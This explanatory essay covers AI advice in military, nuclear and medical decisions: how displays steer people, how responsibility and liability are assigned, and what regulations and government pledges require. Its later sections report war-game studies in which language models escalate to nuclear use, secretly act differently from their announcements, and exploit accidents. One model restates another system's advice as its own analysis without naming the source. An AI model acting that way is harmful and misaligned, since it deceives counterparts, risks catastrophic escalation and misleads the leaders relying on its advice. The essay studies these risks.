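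Asymmetric advice suits a country that can delay a nuclear response, but a ship's crew under missile attack also needs a rule for when to fire.

### How a neutral display can steer

Asymmetric advice also assumes that evidence about the irreversible step won't push people towards it, but Zhang and colleagues' study of pilots shows that it easily can. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, a reasonable alternative to Hanover. Pilots with the plain table barely mentioned the wet runways, but many who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they knew the runways were safe. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

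The order of the table also mattered. In the medical emergency, six of the eight pilots with continuous support considered only the airport in the first row, which was the nearest because the system sorted airports by flying time. That order was sensible for a heart attack but less useful for the closure at Hamburg. Any order puts some airport first, and alphabetical order would only make the choice arbitrary.

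Leaving information out of a display can also influence people's decisions. The table had no column for traffic, and several pilots overlooked traffic even though the researchers had told them that the AI considered only what the table showed. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues had removed the source names, and some people judged the documents more credible if they contained statistics. A display of exact figures might seem reliable for the same reason, even if the sensor is faulty.

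Even a simple alarm changes how people weigh what they see. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence and finds that people need less of it to agree with an alarm than to disagree with it. The label "unknown, assumed enemy" on Flight 655 may have had a similar effect on the crew of the Vincennes.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of steering. Two displays could each lead a crew to make ten mistakes among 50 attackers and 50 airliners, but with one the crew might fire at ten airliners, and with the other it might let ten attackers through. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) addresses this in an experiment with 290 people who looked for themes in texts. It measures how well they could tell whether a theme was present separately from how ready they were to say that it was.

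Designers can check whether a layout steers crews by showing different crews the same data with the rows reordered or the colours removed. If the crews' decisions change, the layout is influencing them, and the designers can compare that influence with the effect of an explicit recommendation. Zhang and colleagues' Hamburg flight allows a rough comparison. Compared with the plain table, continuous support, which recommended nothing, led three more pilots to overlook the traffic, and recommendations led five more to do so.

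## Accountability: who answers for advice followed or refused

When a machine's output leads someone to a bad decision, a court or inquiry has to work out how much of the decision was the person's own. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes between role, causal, legal and moral responsibility.

Suppose a ship's officer must approve every missile launch. An AI advisor recommends firing at an aircraft, she approves within five seconds, and the aircraft turns out to be an airliner. She has role responsibility because approving launches was her job. Her causal responsibility, or how much she affected the outcome, may be small if she approves nearly everything the AI recommends. She may also deserve little moral blame if she had no way to check the recommendation. A court could still hold her fully liable. Douer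 and Meyer warn that people can bear full legal responsibility for outcomes they could hardly influence.

### How much the person adds

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility by how well the machine's output predicts what the person does. If an observer who sees only the recommendation can always predict the officer's choice, she adds nothing of her own. They express this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice that could equally go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. When a machine recommends and a person decides, the person's share is:

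person's share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's choice and Y is the recommendation. H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice before anyone sees the recommendation, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose the machine recommends firing at half of all aircraft and holding fire for the rest, and the officer follows 99% of each kind of recommendation. Before the recommendation, she is equally likely to fire or hold fire, so H(X) is 1 bit. Afterwards, the uncertainty about her choice is −0.99 × log₂(0.99) − 0.01 × log₂(0.01), or about 0.08 bits, so her share is 8%.

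| Recommendations the officer follows | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

The officer has the final say in every row. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share of responsibility is often low even in systems that give the person major tasks, and that policies of keeping "humans in the loop" are therefore misleading.

A low share doesn't prove that the officer is careless. If she checks every case thoroughly and the machine is very accurate, she will agree with it 99% of the time and have the same 8% share as someone who clicks without looking. An officer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. The measure also fails when the outcome never varies. If officers at a warning centre rejected every attack alarm, as Petrov rejected his in 1983, the share would be zero divided by zero.

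Douer and Meyer assume that conditions stay stable and that the person knows how accurate the machine is, and they leave out the effects of time. The later *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) is a proof of concept that leaves more complex automation to future work.

Withholding recommendations doesn't necessarily give the person a larger share. The general version of the formula counts everything the machine contributes, including its sensor readings. A sailor who always followed the old Navy manual's rule of treating a silent contact as an enemy would add nothing to the sensor reading. His share of the identification would be zero, even though the machine had recommended nothing.

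The measure averages over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a single accident. Douer and Meyer also discuss a model that assigns each person a share of responsibility for one past event, equal to 1/(N + 1). N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action. If two officers order a launch and either order would have been enough, N is 1 for each, so each gets a half. The officer who approved the shot at the airliner gets the full share, because the missile would not have left the ship without her approval.

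So the same officer can have 8% of the responsibility for how the system behaves in general and 100% for one shot. Because an inquiry starts from the shot, investigators can easily overlook how little she usually contributes. A designer choosing between displays needs the general figure.

### The price of overruling a machine

Fear of blame may lead people to follow advice they doubt. In 2014 Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an official who wrongly overrides a machine will bear the blame, while one who follows its bad advice can blame the machine. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) applies this argument to military staff, whose careers may suffer if they wrongly overrule a system.

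The best evidence comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a doctor choosing a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that choice.

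In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults. They also surveyed German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI had recommended it | Standard dose, AI had advised the high one | High dose, AI had recommended it | High dose, AI had advised the standard one |
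|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 survey, doctors who gave the same dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard or high. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored only 0.68 points higher than those who gave the high one, so agreeing with the AI raised ratings more than following normal medical practice did. The two groups of doctors with the highest ratings had both followed advice that turned out badly, so compliance seems to protect the people who comply.

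The effect was smaller in the newer American survey, where agreement with the AI made a difference of 0.42 points. The two surveys recruited people differently, so this may not reflect a change in public opinion. German physicians were more lenient than the other groups, and the AI's support clearly affected their judgments only when the doctor gave the high dose.

These experiments can't show whether agreeing with an AI protects doctors or disagreeing with it harms them, because every doctor in them had one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that can. More than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, involving bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed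 the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

Disagreeing with the AI raised the share of participants who sided with the patient by almost 20 percentage points, while agreeing with it lowered that share by only about six. Agreement protected the radiologist more when participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Only a third then sided with the patient after both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding.

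The AI in this experiment gave an assessment, not a recommendation. If a hospital removed the AI's treatment advice but kept the message "abnormal", its radiologists would probably still face the penalty for disagreeing. To remove that penalty, the hospital would need the AI to report the evidence without such a label.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in March 2026, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct flag. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. The design described earlier, in which people make a first judgement before they see the advice, may therefore protect them legally. But reading the scan twice is also more work, so the experiment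 can't show whether people gave the radiologist credit for the extra effort or for his independent first reading.

These judgements can push doctors towards excessive caution. Suppose a radiologist is 95% sure that a flag for a bleed is false. If he dismisses it and the bleed is real, about three in four jurors might side against him. Another scan removes most of that risk for him, but the patient has to go through it and someone has to pay for it. In air defence, following a recommendation to fire could kill people, so an officer who complies to protect herself may do far more harm.

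Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by Medical Economics (2025), thinks the safest use of AI in medicine is still to confirm a doctor's own judgement. But she expects jurors may come to see following AI as reasonable even when it departs from normal care. If she is right, the penalty for overruling AI could grow as it improves.

None of these experiments imitates a full trial, with opposing experts and a jury that debates the case. Tacconelli and colleagues note that people might judge decisions made under time pressure differently. Jurors might be kinder to someone who had only 20 seconds, or they might think that someone with so little time should have trusted the machine. People conducting a military inquiry may also judge differently from civilians who read a short story about a doctor.

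An organisation can penalise staff for refusing advice without putting them on trial. Amoroso and colleagues cite an anonymous source in the Israeli military who told +972 Magazine that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. If that account is accurate, rejecting a machine's suggestion counted against staff even when the rejection was correct.

### The operator as a crumple zone

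The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that people who comply with a machine may take the blame for its failures. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Douer and Meyer explain that this can happen because designers often keep a person in the system to deal with unexpected events, even if nobody in that position could do so. When the system fails, that person carries the moral and legal responsibility.

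The uneven-blame argument and Elish's reply can both be right. An operator who complies may be blamed less than one who overrules the machine and is wrong, but may still take blame that belongs to the designers. In the Brown experiment, half the participants held the radiologist liable for a bleed that the AI had also missed.

Evidence-only designs may make this worse. If a company's machine recommended "engage", an inquiry can at least examine and criticise that advice. If the machine displayed only readings, the company can argue that the correct altitude was on the screen and the officer failed to read it. Investigators have months to find the one reading that mattered among dozens, while the officer may have had 20 seconds. The inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot incidents both had to separate what crews could have noticed from what they had time to notice.

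By Douer and Meyer's measure, an officer who interprets raw readings in her own way has a large causal share. But the measure doesn't account for confusing readings or too little time, so in either case that share would be a poor reason to blame her. Whoever chose the readings, their layout and the time available should answer for those choices, whether or not the machine also gave advice.

### A legal answer from American hospitals

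American law on clinical software gives one answer to the question of who must check a machine's advice. Congress excluded some clinical decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device in December 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). To escape device regulation, software must meet four criteria:

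1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as the heart's electrical activity.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software uses, describe in plain language how its algorithm works and how they tested it, and point out any missing or corrupted patient data. It also recommends putting the details that matter most for the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader.

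In its 2022 guidance, the agency interpreted the third criterion narrowly. Software had to offer a list of options, so software that gave a single specific directive did not qualify, and neither did software meant for time-critical decisions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts the objection that developers seemed to need a list even when doctors had only one sensible option, as they sometimes do.

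FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. The agency still holds that a specific directive fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history. The agency also moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth because it reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when the user lacks time to consider other information. A corrected version later that month removed some leftover references to the old rule.

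The guidance gives pairs of examples that show the effect of urgency.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a type of care for long-term back pain | Recommends care for sudden back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements, so that staff can respond at once |

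Emergency software isn't exempt from regulation as a medical device just because it makes no recommendation. An alert that only warns of sepsis or a stroke is still a device, because the FDA treats the warning as a specific diagnostic output that supports a time-critical decision. This fits the experiments in which people followed a machine's wrong diagnosis even though it came with no recommended action.

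The FDA also allows software to recommend action in emergencies. Under the law, a doctor is left to check the software's reasoning if she has time, and the FDA oversees the software if she doesn't. A defibrillator works on the same principle, since engineers and regulators can examine its error rates before any bystander uses it.

The weak point is the assumption that a doctor who can review the reasoning will do so. The fourth criterion concerns what the software lets doctors do, and people often leave supporting documents unopened even when they have time. Covington adds that the guidance doesn't define "time critical" or "clinically appropriate", doesn't address AI specifically, and doesn't change the agency's overall approach to urgent software. The classification determines only how FDA oversees the software, not whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer must pay when a patient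 is harmed.

### Human judgement in military rules

Military rules have relied more on the person who makes the decision. The American policy that Douer and Meyer quote requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allowed weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision only for local defence, such as protecting ships and bases. British policy was that weapons would always be under human control and that no offensive system should attack without involving a person.

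These rules set conditions on weapons. A system that only advises appears to meet them automatically because a person makes the final choice, even if that person follows 99.9% of its recommendations. Douer and Meyer would assign an officer who did so about 1% of the responsibility.

Amoroso and colleagues therefore want to extend "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons to decision support. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that people must be able to assess whether a weapon will attack only legitimate targets, and to intervene. Amoroso and colleagues adapt this condition to machines that advise. People would have to be able to check whether the machine's detections are true, form a considered judgement about its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice.

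To achieve this, they suggest displays that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility from design to use, and training in scepticism. They would prefer a treaty but would accept national doctrine and military manuals instead.

Amoroso and colleagues' condition resembles the FDA's fourth criterion, because both require that the user can judge the advice independently. When there isn't enough time for that, medical software comes under a regulator's oversight, but Amoroso and colleagues describe no comparable outside reviewer for military advice. A crew facing a ballistic missile might be unable to meet the condition, and forbidding recommendations for that reason could leave a city undefended.

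The Red Cross's original condition could avoid this problem because it calls for limits on how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates, which commanders can set before the emergency. They might let the AI recommend firing only at ballistic missiles, in one area, on a day when no friendly aircraft are flying there. The commander who set the limits would then answer for them, and the crew for staying within them.

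Amoroso and colleagues argue for keeping a human in charge to catch the machine's failures, to have someone who can answer for the result, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. An organisation could put an officer's name on decisions she can't check. She would then answer for the result without being able to catch the machine's failures, which would produce the crumple zone Elish describes.

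States may also have to answer for acting on false advice. If a machine wrongly reports an attack and a country strikes back in good faith, lawyers would have to decide whether an honest mistake excuses the strike. Amoroso and colleagues note that scholars have done little research on this question, and mostly for cyberattacks, although a mistaken nuclear response would be far worse.

### What the log would have to show

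To determine whether advice caused an act, investigators have to ask what the person would have done without it. They can't tell from a log that reads "recommendation: engage; operator: accepted", because the operator might have fired anyway, but more detailed records would help.

| What to record | What it helps an inquiry find out |
|---|---|
| The data the machine received, its software version and its threshold | Whether the advice was reasonable on that data |
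| What each person's screen displayed, and when | Whether the person could have seen contrary evidence |
| The person's own assessment before the advice, if there was time for one | Whether the advice changed it |
| What the person opened, and how long before responding | Whether there was any check |
| What colleagues said by voice | Whether the belief came from the machine at all |
| Acceptance, refusal or no response | Whether the person decided or the default took over |

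The Vincennes investigators lacked console recordings for the captain and his main adviser, the two people whose use of the data mattered most. Response times can also help show whether an officer looked at the evidence. An officer who accepts a recommendation after half a second probably hasn't, while one who takes 15 seconds may have looked at it or may have been busy with something else.

In a single case, the most useful record is the officer's judgement before she saw the advice. If she recorded "probably an airliner", saw "engage" and then fired, the advice very likely changed her mind. Without that record, an inquiry has to compare many cases. Suppose officers in a simulator fire at 60 of 100 ambiguous aircraft when the machine recommends it, and at 20 of 100 similar aircraft when trainers withhold the recommendation at random. At most 20 of the 60 shots would have happened anyway,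 so the advice caused at least two-thirds of them. This would show how strongly the advice usually influences officers, but it wouldn't prove that the advice changed one officer's decision in a real emergency.

The organisation also has to keep records of uneventful decisions, including correct refusals. Douer and Meyer's measure requires data on the machine's outputs and people's choices over a long period, and reviewers would judge an officer's one bad override differently if they knew the officer had also made 30 good ones.

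Logging could discourage people from overruling the machine, because a recorded warning that someone dismissed is powerful evidence against them. The Brown experiment suggests a partial remedy, which is to show whoever judges the case both the log and the machine's error rates. For a missile-warning alert like the earlier example, this would mean telling them that about 99 in 100 such alerts are false.

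## Escalation: how advice changes a crisis

In a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, a false assessment by one can help make itself true, because the rival sees how that state reacts to it and reacts in turn. This differs from a ship's crew mistaking an airliner for a fighter, where the mistake doesn't change what the aircraft is.

### How a false warning seems to confirm itself

Suppose an AI at a country's warning centre wrongly reports that a rival is preparing to attack. The country moves its bombers to their runways so they can escape. The rival's satellites detect the bombers, but its commanders don't know about the false report and have to consider that the bombers may be about to attack. They send their missile submarines to sea, where they are harder to destroy. The AI detects the submarines leaving port, which is also what a country planning an attack might do, and reports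 that an attack has become more likely.

Bayes' rule shows how large the mistake can be. Say the first report put the chance of an attack at 10%. Analysts believe the rival's submarines are ten times as likely to leave port if it is planning an attack as if it isn't. By that ratio, their departure raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, or a probability of 53%. But the analysts' ratio comes from quiet periods. With enemy bombers on their runways, the rival might send out its submarines nine times out of ten even if it had no plan to attack. The correct ratio is then at most about 1.1, and the probability should rise only to 11%. After a second exchange of alerts with the same ratios, the analysts would put the probability at 92%, when it should be 12%.

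This is like the earlier case of two sensors that share a fault, except that here the shared cause is the country's own alert. Analysts can correct for it only if they know what their own forces have done and what the rival could see. An AI that received intelligence about foreign forces but no record of its own country's movements could not make this correction.

The cycle can stop at several points. Officers may reject the first report, as they did in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. The rival may not notice the alert, or may take it for an exercise. The two leaders may also talk, if they have time.

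### What a recommendation adds

An assessment can start this cycle without any recommendation. A recommendation adds risk at the next step, when leaders choose how to respond.

One way advice can change a crisis is through anchoring, the tendency to judge everything against the first figure or proposal one hears. If an AI opens the discussion with "move all bombers to their runways", leaders may argue about how many bombers to move rather than whether to move any. A president who moves half of them may feel cautious, even though the rival will still see a large alert on satellite images. Leaders may also overlook other options, such as telephoning the rival first or waking the crews without moving any aircraft, which the rival probably wouldn't notice.

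A ready-made plan can also speed up the response. If each side takes 10 minutes to answer the other's last move, three alerts by each side take an hour, which leaves time for a telephone call or new satellite images. If recommendations cut each answer to two minutes, the same six alerts take 12 minutes.

These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the experiments described earlier, a biased model's recommendations swayed people, while its flags had no measurable effect. But a diagnosis alone produced about as much automation bias as a diagnosis with repair steps. Advice also doesn't always save time. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

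### A simulated crisis with 113 people

One experiment closely resembled the situation Petrov faced in 1983. In it, 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 1 minute 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

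Two groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators. They believed it came from a language model trained on military data, but the researcher controlled its contents. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
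| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had clearly failed in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

These percentages match 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, but with so few launches, the AI's true effect could be from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

The assessment and the recommendation appeared together, so the experiment can't show which persuaded people. The assessment alone might have been enough. Across all the crises, people tended to launch once they put the chance of a North Korean launch above roughly 61%, so anyone who believed the AI's estimate of 67% would have been over that threshold without any recommendation. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need one group that saw only the percentage and another that saw only the advice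 to strike.

No group received the same advice from a human, either. People may defer to any confident expert, in which case the result isn't specific to machines. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) offers some support for this, although its task had nothing to do with war. Participants could take a sure gain or give it up, and some learned that a predictor had already forecast their choice. They gave up the gain in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. Kahn and colleagues used a design that could settle the question for military advice. People had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft and then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst.

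A single earlier failure removed almost all of the AI's influence, which is a reason to let crews see their system fail badly in training. But the final crisis included only a misleading warning, so we can't tell whether the same people would have dismissed a correct one. Also, 68% of participants said they had no significant expertise in the subject.

The researcher also gave the five crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the final crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 described the indicators themselves as dangerous and didn't mention the advice. Both models are now old, but the result suggests a risk for any chain of AI systems. If one model summarises another's warning without mentioning the source, leaders may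 think the two systems reached the same conclusion independently.

### Language models playing leaders

In most war games with language models, the model plays a national leader and chooses actions itself. These games show how a model acts when it makes the decisions, which may differ from what it would recommend to a person.

The early studies were alarming. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which a model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. The worst was a version of GPT-4 trained without human ratings of its answers. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national-security experts in a US-China war game and found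 that the models could be more aggressive.

To test how easily a user could change this, Elbaum and Panter ran a similar game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack.

| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Instruction to weigh its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
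| Much less randomness in its answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, nuclear attacks disappeared from all ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that earlier studies measured the models' behaviour under particular instructions rather than a fixed tendency. But they tested only one model, and the countries still escalated somewhat by the end of the game. The score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered at once would have scored well. If an instruction of fewer than 50 words can reduce escalation this much, a careless or hawkish one might increase it.

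Newer models still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

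GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games that ended on a fixed turn. During one of the games with a deadline, it wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", but six turns later it chose a large nuclear campaign. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. The deadlines set a last turn, after which the losing side could not recover, but they didn't limit thinking time to seconds or minutes.

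Payne's games also included the first steps of the cycle described above. In 86% of them, the software replaced at least one chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. Models sometimes exploited the misunderstanding instead of trying to correct it. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it could use this to keep territory. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

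A model advising a president would not necessarily behave like these players. Payne gave the models a contest to win and often told them that they would lose allies or their government if they retreated. Some of the leaders they played had a reputation for taking risks. The games are better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on the situation than that a model would urge a president to use nuclear weapons.

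### Language models recommending actions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice. They wrote 76 nuclear crisis scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in each: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They asked every question five times with the options in random order, and varied which nuclear-armed state the model was advising.

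Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Counting both, the rate ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A threat can start a cycle of alerts, so the low rate of recommended strikes is only partly reassuring.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of questions. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who wants that answer and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once. The official can then show the president only that answer.

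However, consistency doesn't make a model safe. Gemini gave the same answer most often but was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9%.

The wording of a question changed some models' advice. When Jensen and colleagues added that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek recommended nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often. The increase was about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and the other models did not change significantly. The state involved made a larger difference. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear recommendations was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear policies and the models' answers often referred to those policies.

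Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show whether experts would threaten nuclear use less often than the models. The models also couldn't recommend getting more information, which is often the best advice after a doubtful warning. The results apply only to the versions tested, and developers change their models frequently.

The experiment with 113 people measured how people respond to scripted advice, while Jensen and colleagues measured the advice that models give with no leader receiving it. Neither study tested a real model advising a person who could question it. A leader might reject most of the nuclear threats that a model proposed, or might ask leading questions until the model agreed with him.

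### The case for restraining advice

An AI could also recommend waiting. In Jensen and colleagues' test, Gemini advised against any escalation 58% of the time, and Elbaum and Panter got even a poorly trained model to escalate less with a short instruction. A recommendation to wait would also anchor the discussion, but at a safer starting point. Nobody has shown how well such advice works on people, and no participant in the simulated crisis faced alarming indicators while the AI advised patience.

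AI might also help leaders see a crisis as their rival does. The scholars Holmes and Wheeler argue that its "detached and unemotional analysis" could improve leaders' understanding of the other side and leave more room for restraint. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic software reportedly helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

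A model that understands its rival can still escalate, though. In one of Payne's games, Claude reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised the same kind of spiral but launched a large nuclear campaign anyway, on the grounds that backing down would look weak.

An advisor could interrupt the cycle more directly by putting both sides' moves on one timeline. A line such as "their submarines left port 40 minutes after our bombers moved" would give leaders the fact that the analysts in the earlier example overlooked, without recommending anything.

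Models could also suggest options that leaders had not considered. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added to the choices. In the nuclear crises, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all topics, their alternatives often combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives had a nuclear element. This suggests that fixed options can make a model's advice look cruder than it would be in conversation.

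The strongest argument for AI advice is that leaders without it would still hear urgent advice from people, which can also be wrong, as it was on the Vincennes. Critics therefore need to show that AI advice is worse than what a general or adviser would say in the same few minutes, and the experiments so far don't make that comparison.

Restraint can also put a side at a disadvantage. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its games against the other models, which came to exploit its restraint. But waiting for a second sensor to confirm a warning, unlike giving way in a dispute, concedes nothing to the rival if enough forces would survive an attack. Asymmetric advice is therefore better suited to checking warnings than to bargaining.

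### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, collects their statements in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which it last reviewed in July 2026. The wording of each promise determines whether it covers the advice leaders receive or only their final decision.

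| State | Promise | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions (2022) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Endorsed an international document with the same phrase (2024) | Yes, by endorsement |
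| China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024, with the United States) | Only the decision |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons stay under human control (2026) | Only the decision |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" (2026) | Unclear |
| Israel and North Korea | None listed | No |

The word "informing" matters because warnings, assessments and recommendations all inform a decision. Even so, none of these promises forbids an AI from recommending a nuclear strike. If an officer read the AI's recommendation aloud to the president, he would arguably be the human in the loop, even if he had no time to check it. The American definition of a human in the loop doesn't settle this, because it concerns a person who selects and authorises a weapon's targets. According to the Arms Control Association, states have not agreed on definitions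 or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to analyse vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He did not say that it recommends nuclear strikes.

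The United Nations General Assembly went somewhat further in December 2025, when it adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), that demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. These could include systems that carry warnings and advice. The preamble also mentions distorted decision-making and shorter response times. But the specific policy it urges states to adopt is narrower. It says these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons, so an AI that only recommended a strike could comply.

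The resolution does not bind states. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with a wider objection to global rules for AI. Britain, France and the United States thus voted against a resolution whose main demand resembles their own promise.

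In October 2026, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the United Nations was starting a new initiative on military AI. On 4 December, 75 countries that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Keeping a weapon under human control does not prevent an AI from recommending its use.
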